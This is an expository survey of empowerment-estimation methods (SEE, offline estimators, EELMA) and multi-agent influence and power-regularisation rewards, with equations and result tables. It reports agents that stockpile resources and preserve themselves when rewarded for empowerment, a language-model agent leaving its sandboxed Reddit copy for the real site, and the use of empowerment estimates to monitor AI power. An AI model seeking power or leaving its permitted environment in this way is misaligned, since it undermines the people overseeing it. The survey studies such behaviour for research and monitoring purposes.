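An agent has many options in a state if it can carry out many skills there that lead to clearly different results. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which trains two policies. The skill policy carries out skills, and the estimate of empowerment depends on how well a decoder can tell them apart. The control policy moves the agent to states where the estimate is high. Each round of training has five steps:

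1. The control policy moves the agent for 100 steps. Call the state it reaches $s_0$.
2. The program draws a skill $z$ at random, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the run.
3. A decoder looks at $s_0$ and a later state and learns to guess $z$. It trains on recent runs with a loss of the InfoNCE type.
4. The skill policy receives the reward $\log_2 \frac{q(z\mid s_0,s')}{p(z)}$, where $q$ is the decoder's probability for the true skill and $p$ is the probability of drawing it.
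5. The program averages the expected reward of eight random skills from a state. The control policy receives this average as its own reward.

With four equally likely skills that each lead to a different corner of a room, the decoder can always identify the skill, and the estimate is 2 bits. In a locked cupboard, all four skills end in the same place, the decoder can only guess, and the estimate is 0. SEE draws from a continuous range of skills, but the principle is the same. If $V(s_0,z)$ is the discounted average reward of skill $z$ from $s_0$, then

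$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[V(s_0,z)\right] \;\le\; I(Z;S_+\mid s_0) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s_0),$$

where $S_+$ is the state at a random later time. The first inequality is the variational lower bound again, and the second holds because the skills are only one of many sets of policies that the agent could follow.

The guarantee requires accurate values of $V$, which another network has to learn. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is not met in practice. In the robot tasks, they also reuse old records by giving them new skills and starting points, which makes training more efficient but biases the values.

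### A survival game without points

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons. At each step, the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing what it can see and chooses one of 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or building a furnace. Ji and colleagues used these achievements to evaluate the agent but never rewarded it for them.

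After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per run. The best earlier method cited for exploring the game without its rewards reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. In one run, the control policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a tree, build a furnace or defeat an enemy.

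This comparison favours SEE in two ways. First, the billion steps leave out the extra runs used to train the decoder, in which the program copied a state of the game and tried new skills from there. These runs added 0.9 steps for every step counted, and a robot in a real building couldn't copy its situation in this way. Second, the estimate counted only changes to the agent's inventory, and many of the achievements later used to evaluate the agent are for collecting, making or placing items. Choosing the inventory therefore steered the agent towards some of those achievements.

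### An ant, a ball and three blocks

The other tests used simulated robots with continuous movements. In the first, a four-legged "ant" started near a corner of a closed arena, and the estimate covered all 42 variables that describe the ant and a ball. The control policy moved the ant to the central region and kept it there, and the skills spread out from that region in all directions. In the second, the estimate covered only the ball's position. The control policy moved the ant to the ball, and the skills kicked and dribbled the ball in different directions. In the third, a robot gripper shared a play area with three blocks, and the estimate covered only the blocks' positions. The gripper moved behind the blocks and waited, and the skills then knocked them in different directions.

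A theorem in *The Geometry of Empowerment* helps explain why the ant heads for the centre. Ji and colleagues prove that

$$\mathfrak{E}(s_0) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ contains every distribution of future states that the agent can produce from $s_0$. Suppose an observer has to forecast the agent's future with a single distribution $q$, and the agent then does whatever makes the forecast worst. Empowerment is the error, in bits, that even the best forecast can't avoid. In a corner, every possible future begins in the same part of the arena, so one forecast fits them all fairly well. The central state in this sense need not be the middle of the map. On a small grid where a key gave access to more cells, an agent maximising exact empowerment first fetched the key and then went to the middle of the area it had opened up.

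For comparison, Ji and colleagues ran the two older estimators, Mohamed and Rezende's decoder method and Zhao and co-authors' Gaussian channel, on the three robot tasks. The ant did not learn to walk to the centre of the arena with either estimator, and it hardly moved in either ant task with the decoder method. With the Gaussian channel, it sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the ball is hard to control. In the block task, the robot disturbed the blocks with both estimators but did not stay near them.

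These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because Ji and colleagues had to write their own versions of the older methods. Mohamed and Rezende published no code, and Zhao and co-authors published only part of theirs. Ji and colleagues also trained the older methods with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one they used for SEE, which might account for some of the gap. As a check, they ran their versions on a pendulum and a ball in a box. The Gaussian channel found the states with the highest empowerment and the decoder method didn't, which matches what Zhao and co-authors had reported.

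### Which parts of the method mattered

Ji and colleagues removed parts of SEE one at a time. In one variant, the agent practised skills only from its usual starting position instead of from wherever the control policy had taken it. It learned reasonable skills there, but the control policy no longer reached the centre of the arena or the blocks. A likely reason is that the agent had never practised skills in distant states, so its estimates for those states were guesses.

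The form of the decoder mattered too. SEE scores a skill by

$$f(s_0,s_+,z) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,z^{\top}\left(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0)\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a network that turns a state into a point in an abstract space and $\tau$ is a constant. A skill is a direction in that space, and it scores well if the agent's point has moved that way. This rewards skills that keep going in one direction. A more flexible decoder, which could combine the two states in any way, made the agent worse. In the ball task, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under SEE. In the first ant task, this decoder even produced higher estimates of empowerment while the ant explored less and ended up farther from the centre.

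In Craftax-Classic, by contrast, agents did well even when their estimates were low or invalid. One variant trained the decoder on pairs of states from the middle of a run, where the first state is often enough to identify the skill. Its estimates collapsed, but the agent still unlocked many achievements. Another variant dropped the term that keeps the decoder's probabilities adding up to 1. It unlocked more than nine achievements, the most of any version, but its estimates were no longer valid lower bounds. As a compromise, SEE leaves the term out at first and phases it in between 30% and 80% of the way through training.

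A rising estimate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is gaining useful control, so Ji and colleagues tracked distances and achievements separately. The ablations also suggest that some of the agent's success in the game comes from features that help it explore, because the version that explored best no longer measured empowerment.

### Gathering, building and staying alive

Theorists had long predicted that agents maximising empowerment would collect resources, change their surroundings and avoid death, and the Craftax-Classic agent did all three. It stockpiled wood, saplings and other materials, used a crafting table to make tools, and dodged or killed enemies. Early in training it also surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house for protection from enemies at night.

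Survival is the most informative result. The agent received no reward for staying alive, and its health did not count towards the estimate, but a dead agent can't change its inventory. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it survived. That agent learned to survive but not to craft anything complex, so the desired behaviours did not come from survival alone. The stockpiling is less surprising, because the estimate covered only the inventory.

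The evidence for the house is weaker. It consists of selected images from each of the five training runs, with no data on how often the agents built one or whether it kept them alive. Placing a table or a plant also uses up wood or saplings, a change in the inventory that the decoder can detect. The agents may have been placing items to make their skills distinguishable, with shelter as a side effect.

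This behaviour is power-seeking by design, because the estimate of empowerment was the control policy's only reward. The experiments show that maximising empowerment in a fairly rich world leads to resource gathering and self-preservation. They don't test Turner and co-authors' claim that agents with other goals tend to do the same. They also provide no evidence about disempowerment, because the zombies and skeletons are simple game characters and the experiments didn't measure what they lost.

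### Large estimates from tiny movements

The method's main weakness appears when states are continuous. If the decoder receives positions to many decimal places, it can distinguish a thousand skills that each move one leg by a slightly different amount. This happened in the 42-variable ant task when Ji and colleagues tied the decoder more strictly to the starting state. The estimates were high, but the ant barely moved.

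Belikov's point that noiseless continuous control can carry infinitely many bits already implied that this could happen. *The Geometry of Empowerment* adds a proof that the bits can be nearly useless. Ji and colleagues imagine $K$ skills, each of which takes the agent straight to a different destination and keeps it there. With discount factor $\gamma$, empowerment is $\gamma\log_2 K$, however close together the destinations are. For 1,024 destinations and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 9.9 bits, even if all of them fit within one millimetre. If the agent later receives a task whose reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre, choosing the best of these destinations instead of the worst gains it at most 0.001 units. With a continuous range of destinations within the same millimetre, empowerment is infinite, but the gain is still at most 0.001 units.

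Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment does guarantee a minimum average reward in a world with a finite number of states. Suppose each state's reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance equal to the number of states, and the agent picks its best skill after seeing the rewards. Its average reward is then at least about 0.34 per bit of empowerment. The person at the unlocked door has 1 bit and two possible outcomes. Choosing the better one earns about 0.80 on average, well above the guaranteed 0.34, while a person with no choice earns 0 on average.

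Even here, a state with more bits can be worse. Suppose one agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty, which gives it 1 bit. A second agent aims for one of three outcomes, hits it 80% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two at random, which gives it 0.66 bits. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the first agent earns 0.56 on average and the second earns 0.59. The guarantee also assumes that every state is equally likely to matter. When only a few states matter, an agent can have any number of bits and still gain almost nothing, as with the switchboard that responds while the rooms are blocked.

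SEE uses two remedies, and both make the measure depend on human judgement. The first adds random noise to the states that the decoder sees in the robot tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the ant tasks and 0.01 with the blocks. The decoder then can't rely on differences much smaller than the noise, so whoever sets the noise level decides how large a change must be to count.

The second remedy is to choose which variables the decoder receives. This choice changed the agent's behaviour in the ant tasks. With the same body, arena and algorithm, the ant went to the centre when every variable counted and to the ball when only the ball did. In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because a skill that lowered the agent's health to a precise level would otherwise have counted as control. This was sensible, but it could not have been derived from the definition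 of empowerment alone. Anyone using such an estimate to monitor an AI system would face the same choice with higher stakes. If the variables did not include access rights, for example, the estimate might not register an agent that was collecting them.

### Estimates from recorded data

SEE has to try its skills in the environment, which can be slow or dangerous outside a simulator. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment using only existing records, each containing a state, an action and the next state. The policy that produced the records can be unknown.

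Such records don't reveal which skill the agent was following, so a decoder has nothing to guess. Instead, a network predicts where each of 50 imagined skills would lead. Let $F_z(x\mid s,a)$ be the chance that the agent is in state $x$ at a random time from now on, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows skill $z$. This chance obeys the rule

$$F_z(x\mid s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,F_z(x\mid s') + (1-\gamma)\,[x=s].$$

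Here $[x=s]$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, and $F_z(x\mid s')$ is the same chance for an agent that follows skill $z$ from the next state $s'$. The network can learn this from single steps, much as the capability network in the previous section did. Meanwhile, a policy adjusts the 50 skills to make their predicted futures as different as possible, with a penalty for differing too much from the recorded actions.

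The method partly overcomes the limit that records reveal only effective empowerment, because it can join recorded steps into routes that nobody took from start to finish. It still can't learn what an action does if nobody ever tried it, and the penalty keeps it from relying much on guesses about such actions.

The problem of tiny movements is milder here because 50 skills can carry at most $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits. But in a deterministic environment, any 50 paths that never meet would come close to this maximum, even if they ran side by side. Garg and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the actions, which makes neighbouring paths overlap.

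Garg and colleagues could check the estimates only qualitatively, because computing the true value requires a search over every possible policy, which is impossible in a continuous world. They used simulated environments whose layout suggests where the value should be high or low. In a maze, the estimate was highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. It collapsed at the entrances to teleporters, which send the agent to a random exit. When a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball, the estimate peaked around the ball and fell sharply after each kick. Four other estimators that the researchers adapted to recorded data did worse. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, and another gave values with practically no upper limit.

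This kind of check can expose a bad estimator but can't measure the error of a good one. It also depends on intuition, which people can adjust to fit the result. For example, the estimate fell when a robot arm lifted a block. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper has to stay closed to hold the block, which leaves it less freedom. If the estimate had risen, one could have explained just as easily that the arm could now put the block anywhere.

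In a second test, Garg and colleagues examined whether the estimates were useful. They gave a learning agent a bonus for runs that passed through a state of high estimated empowerment, without penalising it for leaving that state. The agent learned faster and performed better with the bonus than without it on five of nine combinations of task and data, and did about equally well on the other four. The estimates therefore contain some information about where exploring helps. This doesn't establish that they are accurate when measured in bits, or even that they rank most states correctly.

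### Estimates for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page, and writes its next action. Counting outcomes doesn't work well here, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but would be counted as two. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces a method called EELMA, which uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

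EELMA trains two contrastive scores. The first, $f_1$, rates how well an observation and an action together match a later observation, and the second, $f_2$, uses the first observation without the action. The estimate is the average difference,

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_1(o_t,a_t,o_*) - f_2(o_t,o_*)\right],$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ the action and $o_*$ an observation at a random later time. Subtracting $f_2$ removes whatever the starting point predicts by itself, which would otherwise inflate the estimate when candidates come from unrelated records. The difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound, however, so errors can go either way.

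The result is effective empowerment, so an agent would score 0 in any state where it always took the same action, however well it played. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving the agents many goals, so that their actions vary.

EELMA is the only one of the three new methods that its developers compared with nearly exact values. They used two text games small enough for counting: a five-by-five grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, which has 81 possible arrangements. EELMA's ranking of states agreed well with the counted values (rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94). When a language model reworded the observations, counting gave typical errors of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA's were 0.05 and 0.13. The errors in the puzzle are not negligible, since agents had only about 0.29 bits of effective empowerment there when they reasoned step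 by step, and 0.09 when they did not.

The larger tests used WebArena, which contains working copies of websites, and compared the estimates with how well four models did their tasks. Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites and none on the fourth, a shop where tasks also required reasoning about prices. Their measure of performance gives less credit for a task the longer it takes. The choice of measure matters, as the results for three of the models on the copy of Reddit show:

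| Model | Estimated empowerment (bits) | Reward, discounted for time | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.054 | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.421 | 0.015 | 5% |
| o3 | 0.387 | 0.032 | 17% |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest estimate. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation between the estimate and discounted reward was 0.39. Even if the 16 results were independent, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than one time in ten. But none of the simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, had a correlation above 0.16.

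On airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, larger versions of the model Qwen2.5 had higher estimates and performed better. On retail tasks, where all three sizes tested failed at least 93% of the time, the order of the estimates reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message, and EELMA counted the variety of messages as influence.

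The fourth model on the Reddit copy, a version of Qwen2.5, had a fairly high empowerment estimate but did poorly on its tasks. In about 41% of its runs, it left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a case where empowerment fails to predict ability. For monitoring an agent's power, the high estimate is closer to a success, because a monitor should notice when an agent leaves the test environment.

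Song and colleagues also tested monitoring directly. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find the password and type it in. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so only the difference between the scores is meaningful. The difference was clear for passwords but could have been due to chance for usernames.

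EELMA therefore identified an important gain in access without anyone labelling it as important. But the agent's instructions told it where to find the passwords, and its tasks required logging in, so the test does not show an agent seeking power on its own initiative. EELMA's training records also included many successful logins. A monitor might miss the first use of a new kind of access because it would have no examples of what that access makes possible.

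### Longer horizons, richer observations and more agents

Environments can be large in several ways, and the new tests make the most progress on the size of observations. The earlier exact studies described a world by the positions of one or two agents on a grid, while these estimators handle 42 continuous variables or whole web pages. SEE's policies in Craftax-Classic receive 1,345 numbers, though its decoder receives only the 12 that describe the inventory.

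Progress on horizons is more modest. In the robot tasks, SEE and the offline method use an average horizon of about 100 steps, far longer than listing action sequences would allow. In Craftax-Classic, the average is only 20 steps in a run of up to 1,000. An agent whose actions increased its control only after hundreds of steps would receive little credit for them. The horizon also changes which states have high empowerment. In an exact calculation on a grid with two rooms, Ji and colleagues found high empowerment both at the doorway and in the middle of each room when the average horizon was about 2 steps. At about 20 steps, empowerment was concentrated at the doorway.

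None of the tests includes a second agent that learns. The zombies in Craftax-Classic and the customers in τ-bench respond to the agent's actions, but they don't change their policies from one run to the next. SEE already trains its decoder only on recent runs because its skills keep changing. With other learners in the environment, the decoder would also have to adjust to changes in their policies.

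## Experiments with several learning agents

Since 2018, researchers have included measures of influence in the rewards of agents that learn together. Most of these designs reward agents for influencing or responding to one another, in the hope of improving coordination. One design penalises situations in which a single agent could ruin the outcome for the others. The experiments use simulated games with two to five agents, and the main experiments are three to eight years old.

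### Rewarding an agent for changing what others do

In the method of Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earns extra reward when its action changes what another agent does. The calculation answers a counterfactual question: how would the other agent have acted if this one had acted differently? For an agent $k$ and another agent $j$, the program does the following at each step:

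1. It takes the action $a^k$ that agent $k$ chose and computes the probabilities of $j$'s possible responses.
2. It replaces $a^k$ with other actions that $k$ could have chosen and computes $j$'s response probabilities for each of them.
3. It averages these probabilities, weighting each action by how likely $k$ was to choose it. The average describes how $j$ would behave without knowing what $k$ had done.
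4. It measures how much the probabilities from step 1 differ from this average.

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of difference, the influence reward is

$$c^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\,\right],$$

where $s^j$ is what agent $j$ can see. The agent's total reward is $\alpha e^k+\beta c^k$, where $e^k$ is its reward from the game and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Averaged over $k$'s actions, each term of the sum is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

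Suppose a lamp shows the person at the door whether the robot has locked it. The person tries the door 90% of the time when it is unlocked and 10% of the time when it is locked. If the robot locks the door at random half the time, each of its actions earns 0.531 bits of influence reward. If it always unlocks the door, the person's response never differs from the average, so the robot earns no influence reward. A robot trained only on influence would therefore lock the door half the time, which would cut the person's chance of ending up in the room from 90% to 45%.

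Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in ways that don't help them. They tested whether influence helps in practice with groups of five agents in two games where selfish play pays for each agent but leaves everyone worse off. In both games an apple is worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so a greedy group can strip the field. The table shows the total reward of the group at the end of training:

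| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, predicted by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than training on apples alone, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The earlier method requires agents to see one another's rewards, which the influence reward doesn't. Each version's scores come from five runs with the best settings that a random search found.

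In one Cleanup run, the influencer learned to move only when heading for an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether apples had appeared outside their view. In a simpler test, one agent could free another from a box or just eat apples. It opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and in none without it. The agent had no way to close the box again, so the test couldn't show whether it would also trap others to gain influence.

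The version with messages offers more protection against harmful influence. Each agent sends a symbol at every step, and the influence reward trains only the choice of symbols. The listener learns how to act only from the reward for apples and can ignore any symbol, so a speaker should gain influence only by sending something useful. Across 100 training conditions, agents more influenced by messages also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, although good training settings might separately make agents better at listening and at picking apples. Jaques and colleagues add that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would lose its influence, which may not happen when agents meet only once.

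The first version needs direct access to the other agents' policies. In the last version in the table, each agent trains a network to predict what the others will do next and uses the predictions to calculate its own influence. Agents can then train separately, but prediction errors become errors in the reward. Jaques and colleagues therefore rewarded each agent only for influencing agents within its view.

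A high group total can hide an agent that has nothing. Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to pick apples, because the others then found it easier to avoid overharvesting and the total was very high. When they weighted the totals by equality, the influence methods still scored highest. They also found that training agents directly on the group's reward raised the total, but every Cleanup solution that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent without a positive score. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer set of such games, also reports that a shared reward lets some agents benefit from others' work without contributing.

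Researchers still use Cleanup to study cooperation, often giving agents motives other than social influence. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists social influence among several motives that have produced cooperation there. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives agents a concern for others' rewards in Cleanup and Harvest. Much more capable systems also struggle to cooperate. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), some agents running on frontier AI models left the cleaning to others, and no model fully resolved either of the two dilemmas tested.

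### Influence exerted and influence available

The influence reward measures the influence an agent *exerts*, which is a form of effective empowerment, whereas transfer empowerment measures the influence *available* to it. In the lamp example, a robot that always unlocks the door exerts no influence but still has 0.531 bits available.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues argue that available influence is a better training signal than mutual information between agents' actions. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so an agent rewarded for it has a reason to keep varying its behaviour after finding a good strategy. Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted agents to react to what their partners do, because agents that train together often rely on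 one another's habits and fail when those habits change. Their transfer reward therefore trains the agent that responds, whereas Jaques and colleagues' main reward goes to the agent that exerts influence.

The method trains several networks at once. Each agent has a policy, and a value network predicts the rewards that will follow its actions. A source policy $\omega$ and a decoder $q$ estimate empowerment as in the single-agent decoder methods, except that a transition network predicts the effects of the source policy's actions. The agents never carry out these hypothetical actions, so measuring the influence available doesn't disturb their behaviour. For joint empowerment, the estimate is the usual $\log_2 q - \log_2 \omega$, with the actions of all the agents in place of one agent's action. For transfer empowerment from agent $k$ to agent $j$, the decoder guesses only $k$'s action and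 also sees $j$'s response, $\pi^j(s')$:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}}^{k\to j} = \log_2 q(a^k\mid \pi^j(s'),s,s') - \log_2 \omega^k(a^k\mid s).$$

The estimates of transfer and joint empowerment are both, on average, variational lower bounds on the information that the decoder can use. The program adds one of them to the game's reward without weighting it, so the result depends on the scale of the game's rewards. Transfer empowerment needs an estimate for every ordered pair of agents (6 for three agents and 90 for ten), while joint empowerment needs only one.

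Neither estimate directly measures whether agents react to one another. In the transfer formula, the decoder also takes the next state $s'$ as input, and $s'$ must contain any message the listener receives. A perfect decoder could recover the message from $s'$, so a listener that ignored it would get the same estimate as one that obeyed it. The listener has a reason to respond only if the decoder is imperfect. Joint empowerment can be high without any interaction. Two people in separate buildings, who can each open a door or leave it shut, have 2 bits of joint empowerment and no influence on each other.

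### What social empowerment improved

Van der Heiden and colleagues used three cooperative tasks. In the first, a speaker can see which landmark is the target and sends symbols to a listener that has to move there. In the harder version, there are six landmarks, only five symbols and six obstacles that the listener can't see. In the second task, three agents have to reach three different landmarks without colliding, and they aren't told who should go where. In the third, three simulated cars have to stay on the road and avoid one another.

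The baselines were DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), in which agents learn separately, and MADDPG, a multi-agent version in which the value networks see every agent's observations during training. Van der Heiden and colleagues also ran their own comparison with the social influence reward:

| Training | Harder speaker task: target reached | Harder speaker task: obstacle hit | Three landmarks: success | Three landmarks: collisions |
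|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 30.1% | 60.8% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| MADDPG | 40.5% | 49.4% | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Social influence | 31.5% | 51.2% | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Transfer empowerment | 61.1% | 31.1% | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Joint empowerment | not tested | not tested | 95.9% | 13.3% |

In the easier speaker task, with three landmarks and three symbols, transfer empowerment made no clear difference. The listener reached the target 91.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% under MADDPG. In the driving task, joint empowerment cut collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%, and among obstacles from 31.9% to 12.4%. The figures have no error margins, so it is hard to tell how much they would vary between training runs.

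The steepest drop in collisions probably came from agents keeping their distance from each other. Van der Heiden and colleagues explain that joint empowerment is low when agents have little room to move, and in one example an agent skipped the nearest landmark to stay clear of a partner. This behaviour is useful, but rewarding agents for having free space around them might produce it just as well.

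The claim about robustness has less support. During training, agents with an empowerment reward reached higher average rewards in the first two tasks while their partners were still changing, which shows some tolerance of gradual change. But van der Heiden and colleagues did not pair their agents with partners they had not trained with, and they list this as future work. A listener that relies on every message might do worse than a more independent one if the speaker broke down.

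Rewarding agents for their own empowerment can also produce conflict. Shah and colleagues (2026) calculated empowerment for two mechanically coupled agents, each trying to increase its own. Agents of similar strength cooperated, but a stronger agent came to dominate a weaker one. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the same objective split the group into two bands heading in opposite directions. The calculations used known dynamics and no trained networks, so estimation errors from training can't explain these results. Unlike van der Heiden and colleagues' teams, the agents had no shared task reward.

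### Exploring where agents can affect one another

A team may have to discover a joint action before it earns anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, tested two rewards that lead agents to places where they can affect one another. Exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI) rewards agent 1 for changing what happens to agent 2:

$$\log_2\frac{p(s_2'\mid s_1,s_2,a_1,a_2)}{p(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)}.$$

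The numerator is the probability of agent 2's next state given both agents' states and actions, and the denominator is the same probability given only agent 2's state and action. Suppose agent 2 is trying to go through a door that opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch. If agent 1 is there one time in ten, the denominator for getting through is 0.1. When agent 1 is on the switch, the numerator is 1, so agent 1 receives a reward of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. If agent 1 later stands there every time agent 2 tries the door, the denominator rises to 1 and the reward falls to 0. Like the social influence reward, EITI measures the influence an agent exerts. Here it is useful that the bonus shrinks once the agents have learned to use the switch.

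Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) also considers whether the effect is worth anything to agent 2. Its reward is

$$u_2+\gamma\left(1-\frac{p(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)}{p(s_2'\mid s_1,s_2,a_1,a_2)}\right)V_2(s').$$

Here $u_2$ is a curiosity bonus agent 2 receives for rarely visited states, and $V_2(s')$ is the total reward and curiosity bonus it can expect from the next state onwards. In the doorway example, the factor in brackets is 0.9. Agent 1 therefore gets a large bonus if the next room is valuable or unexplored, and almost none once agent 2 has learned that the room is empty.

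Wang and colleagues tested both rewards on five tasks in which agents share a reward that is hard to find. In one maze, two agents had to hold a door open for each other to earn 1,000 points. Agents trained with either EITI or EDTI learned to do this much faster than those trained with the other successful methods, and agents trained with a version of the social influence reward didn't learn it at all. In another maze, a switch opened three doors, but only one room contained a reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still treated the three doors alike, while EDTI distinguished the useful one and performed better. EITI led to faster learning in the first maze, where every interaction mattered, because it didn't require learning the value of each interaction.

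In a third task, two agents had to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. Only EITI and EDTI earned much reward. They succeeded because the box moved only when both agents pushed, so each agent could detect the effect of its own push. On a simulated island, agents could collect treasures worth 10 points or attack a beast together for 300. With the influence rewards, they learned to hunt the beast instead of following the safer strategy of collecting treasures.

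Most of these runs estimated the probabilities by counting, which took about 1.6 gigabytes of memory per agent in the first maze. A small neural network needed less than a thousandth of that and learned the task only slightly more slowly. *PIMAEX* (2025) builds on this work and on Jaques and colleagues' method, and proposes a general form of the influence reward for multi-agent exploration.

In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) look for useful influence after training, without using rewards. They measure how one agent's action changes its teammates' policies, including how certain the teammates become about what to do. In their example, a player opens a lock beside a teammate. If opening the lock clears the way to the goal, the teammate becomes more certain of its next move. If it only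 gives access to irrelevant cells, the teammate has more options but is no closer to succeeding. They argue that certainty can therefore be worth more than extra choices. But a person whose other exits are all locked may also be certain about what to do, so greater certainty doesn't show that an agent has helped.

### Limiting the damage one agent can do

A team that coordinates closely may depend on every member. In one version of Harvest, *SocialJax* reports that a single selfish agent can severely reduce everyone else's rewards by picking the last apple in a patch, which then never grows back. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to avoid such dependence. They define the *adversarial power* of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the reward that $i$ would lose if $j$ took the worst possible action for one step:

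$$\text{power}_{j\to i}(s)=V_i(s)-\min_{a_j}Q_i(s,a_j).$$

$V_i(s)$ is the reward that agent $i$ can expect if all agents follow their usual policies. $Q_i(s,a_j)$ is the reward it can expect if agent $j$ takes action $a_j$ once and then returns to its usual policy. Agent $i$ maximises the sum, over all steps, of its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the adversarial power that $j$ has over it. With more than two agents, the penalty uses the average adversarial power that the other agents have over $i$.

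In a one-step example, an agent can choose a plan worth 3 points or a safer one worth 2. A hostile partner can cut the first plan's value to 0 but can't affect the second. The plans score $3-3\lambda$ and 2, so the agent prefers the safer one when $\lambda$ is above 1/3. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore sets how much performance the agent will give up for protection.

Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state, including states that the agents reach only after something has gone wrong. Otherwise, a team that had avoided a fragile assembly line might form one right after a member failed, because it had trained only for the first failure. They also prove that a stable set of policies exists, in which no agent can improve its balance of reward and power by changing only its own policy.

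At each step, the simpler training method, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), has probability $\lambda$ of replacing a partner's action with one chosen to hurt the learning agent. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) instead estimates the possible damage at every step and subtracts it from the reward. A separate network learns to find the most harmful action. Like SEE in Craftax-Classic, PRIM needs a simulator that can return to the same state so that a different action can be tried.

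The larger tests used a cooking game based on Overcooked. One agent could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. Each agent had a distant pot of its own, and they shared one close pot. The team could make nine soups in 105 steps if one agent used the shared pot, but its partner could then ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both used their own pots, they made eight soups and neither could spoil the other's. In a second version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion that cost 100,000 points. The table gives averages over five runs:

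| Kitchen and training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The power figures can exceed the task reward because they add up the possible damage at each step, as if each step were a separate failure. In the ordinary kitchen, where $\lambda$ was 0.25, PRIM gave up 10% of the task reward and cut adversarial power by about 60%. In the explosive kitchen, it gave up a similar share of the task reward and cut adversarial power more than a thousandfold.

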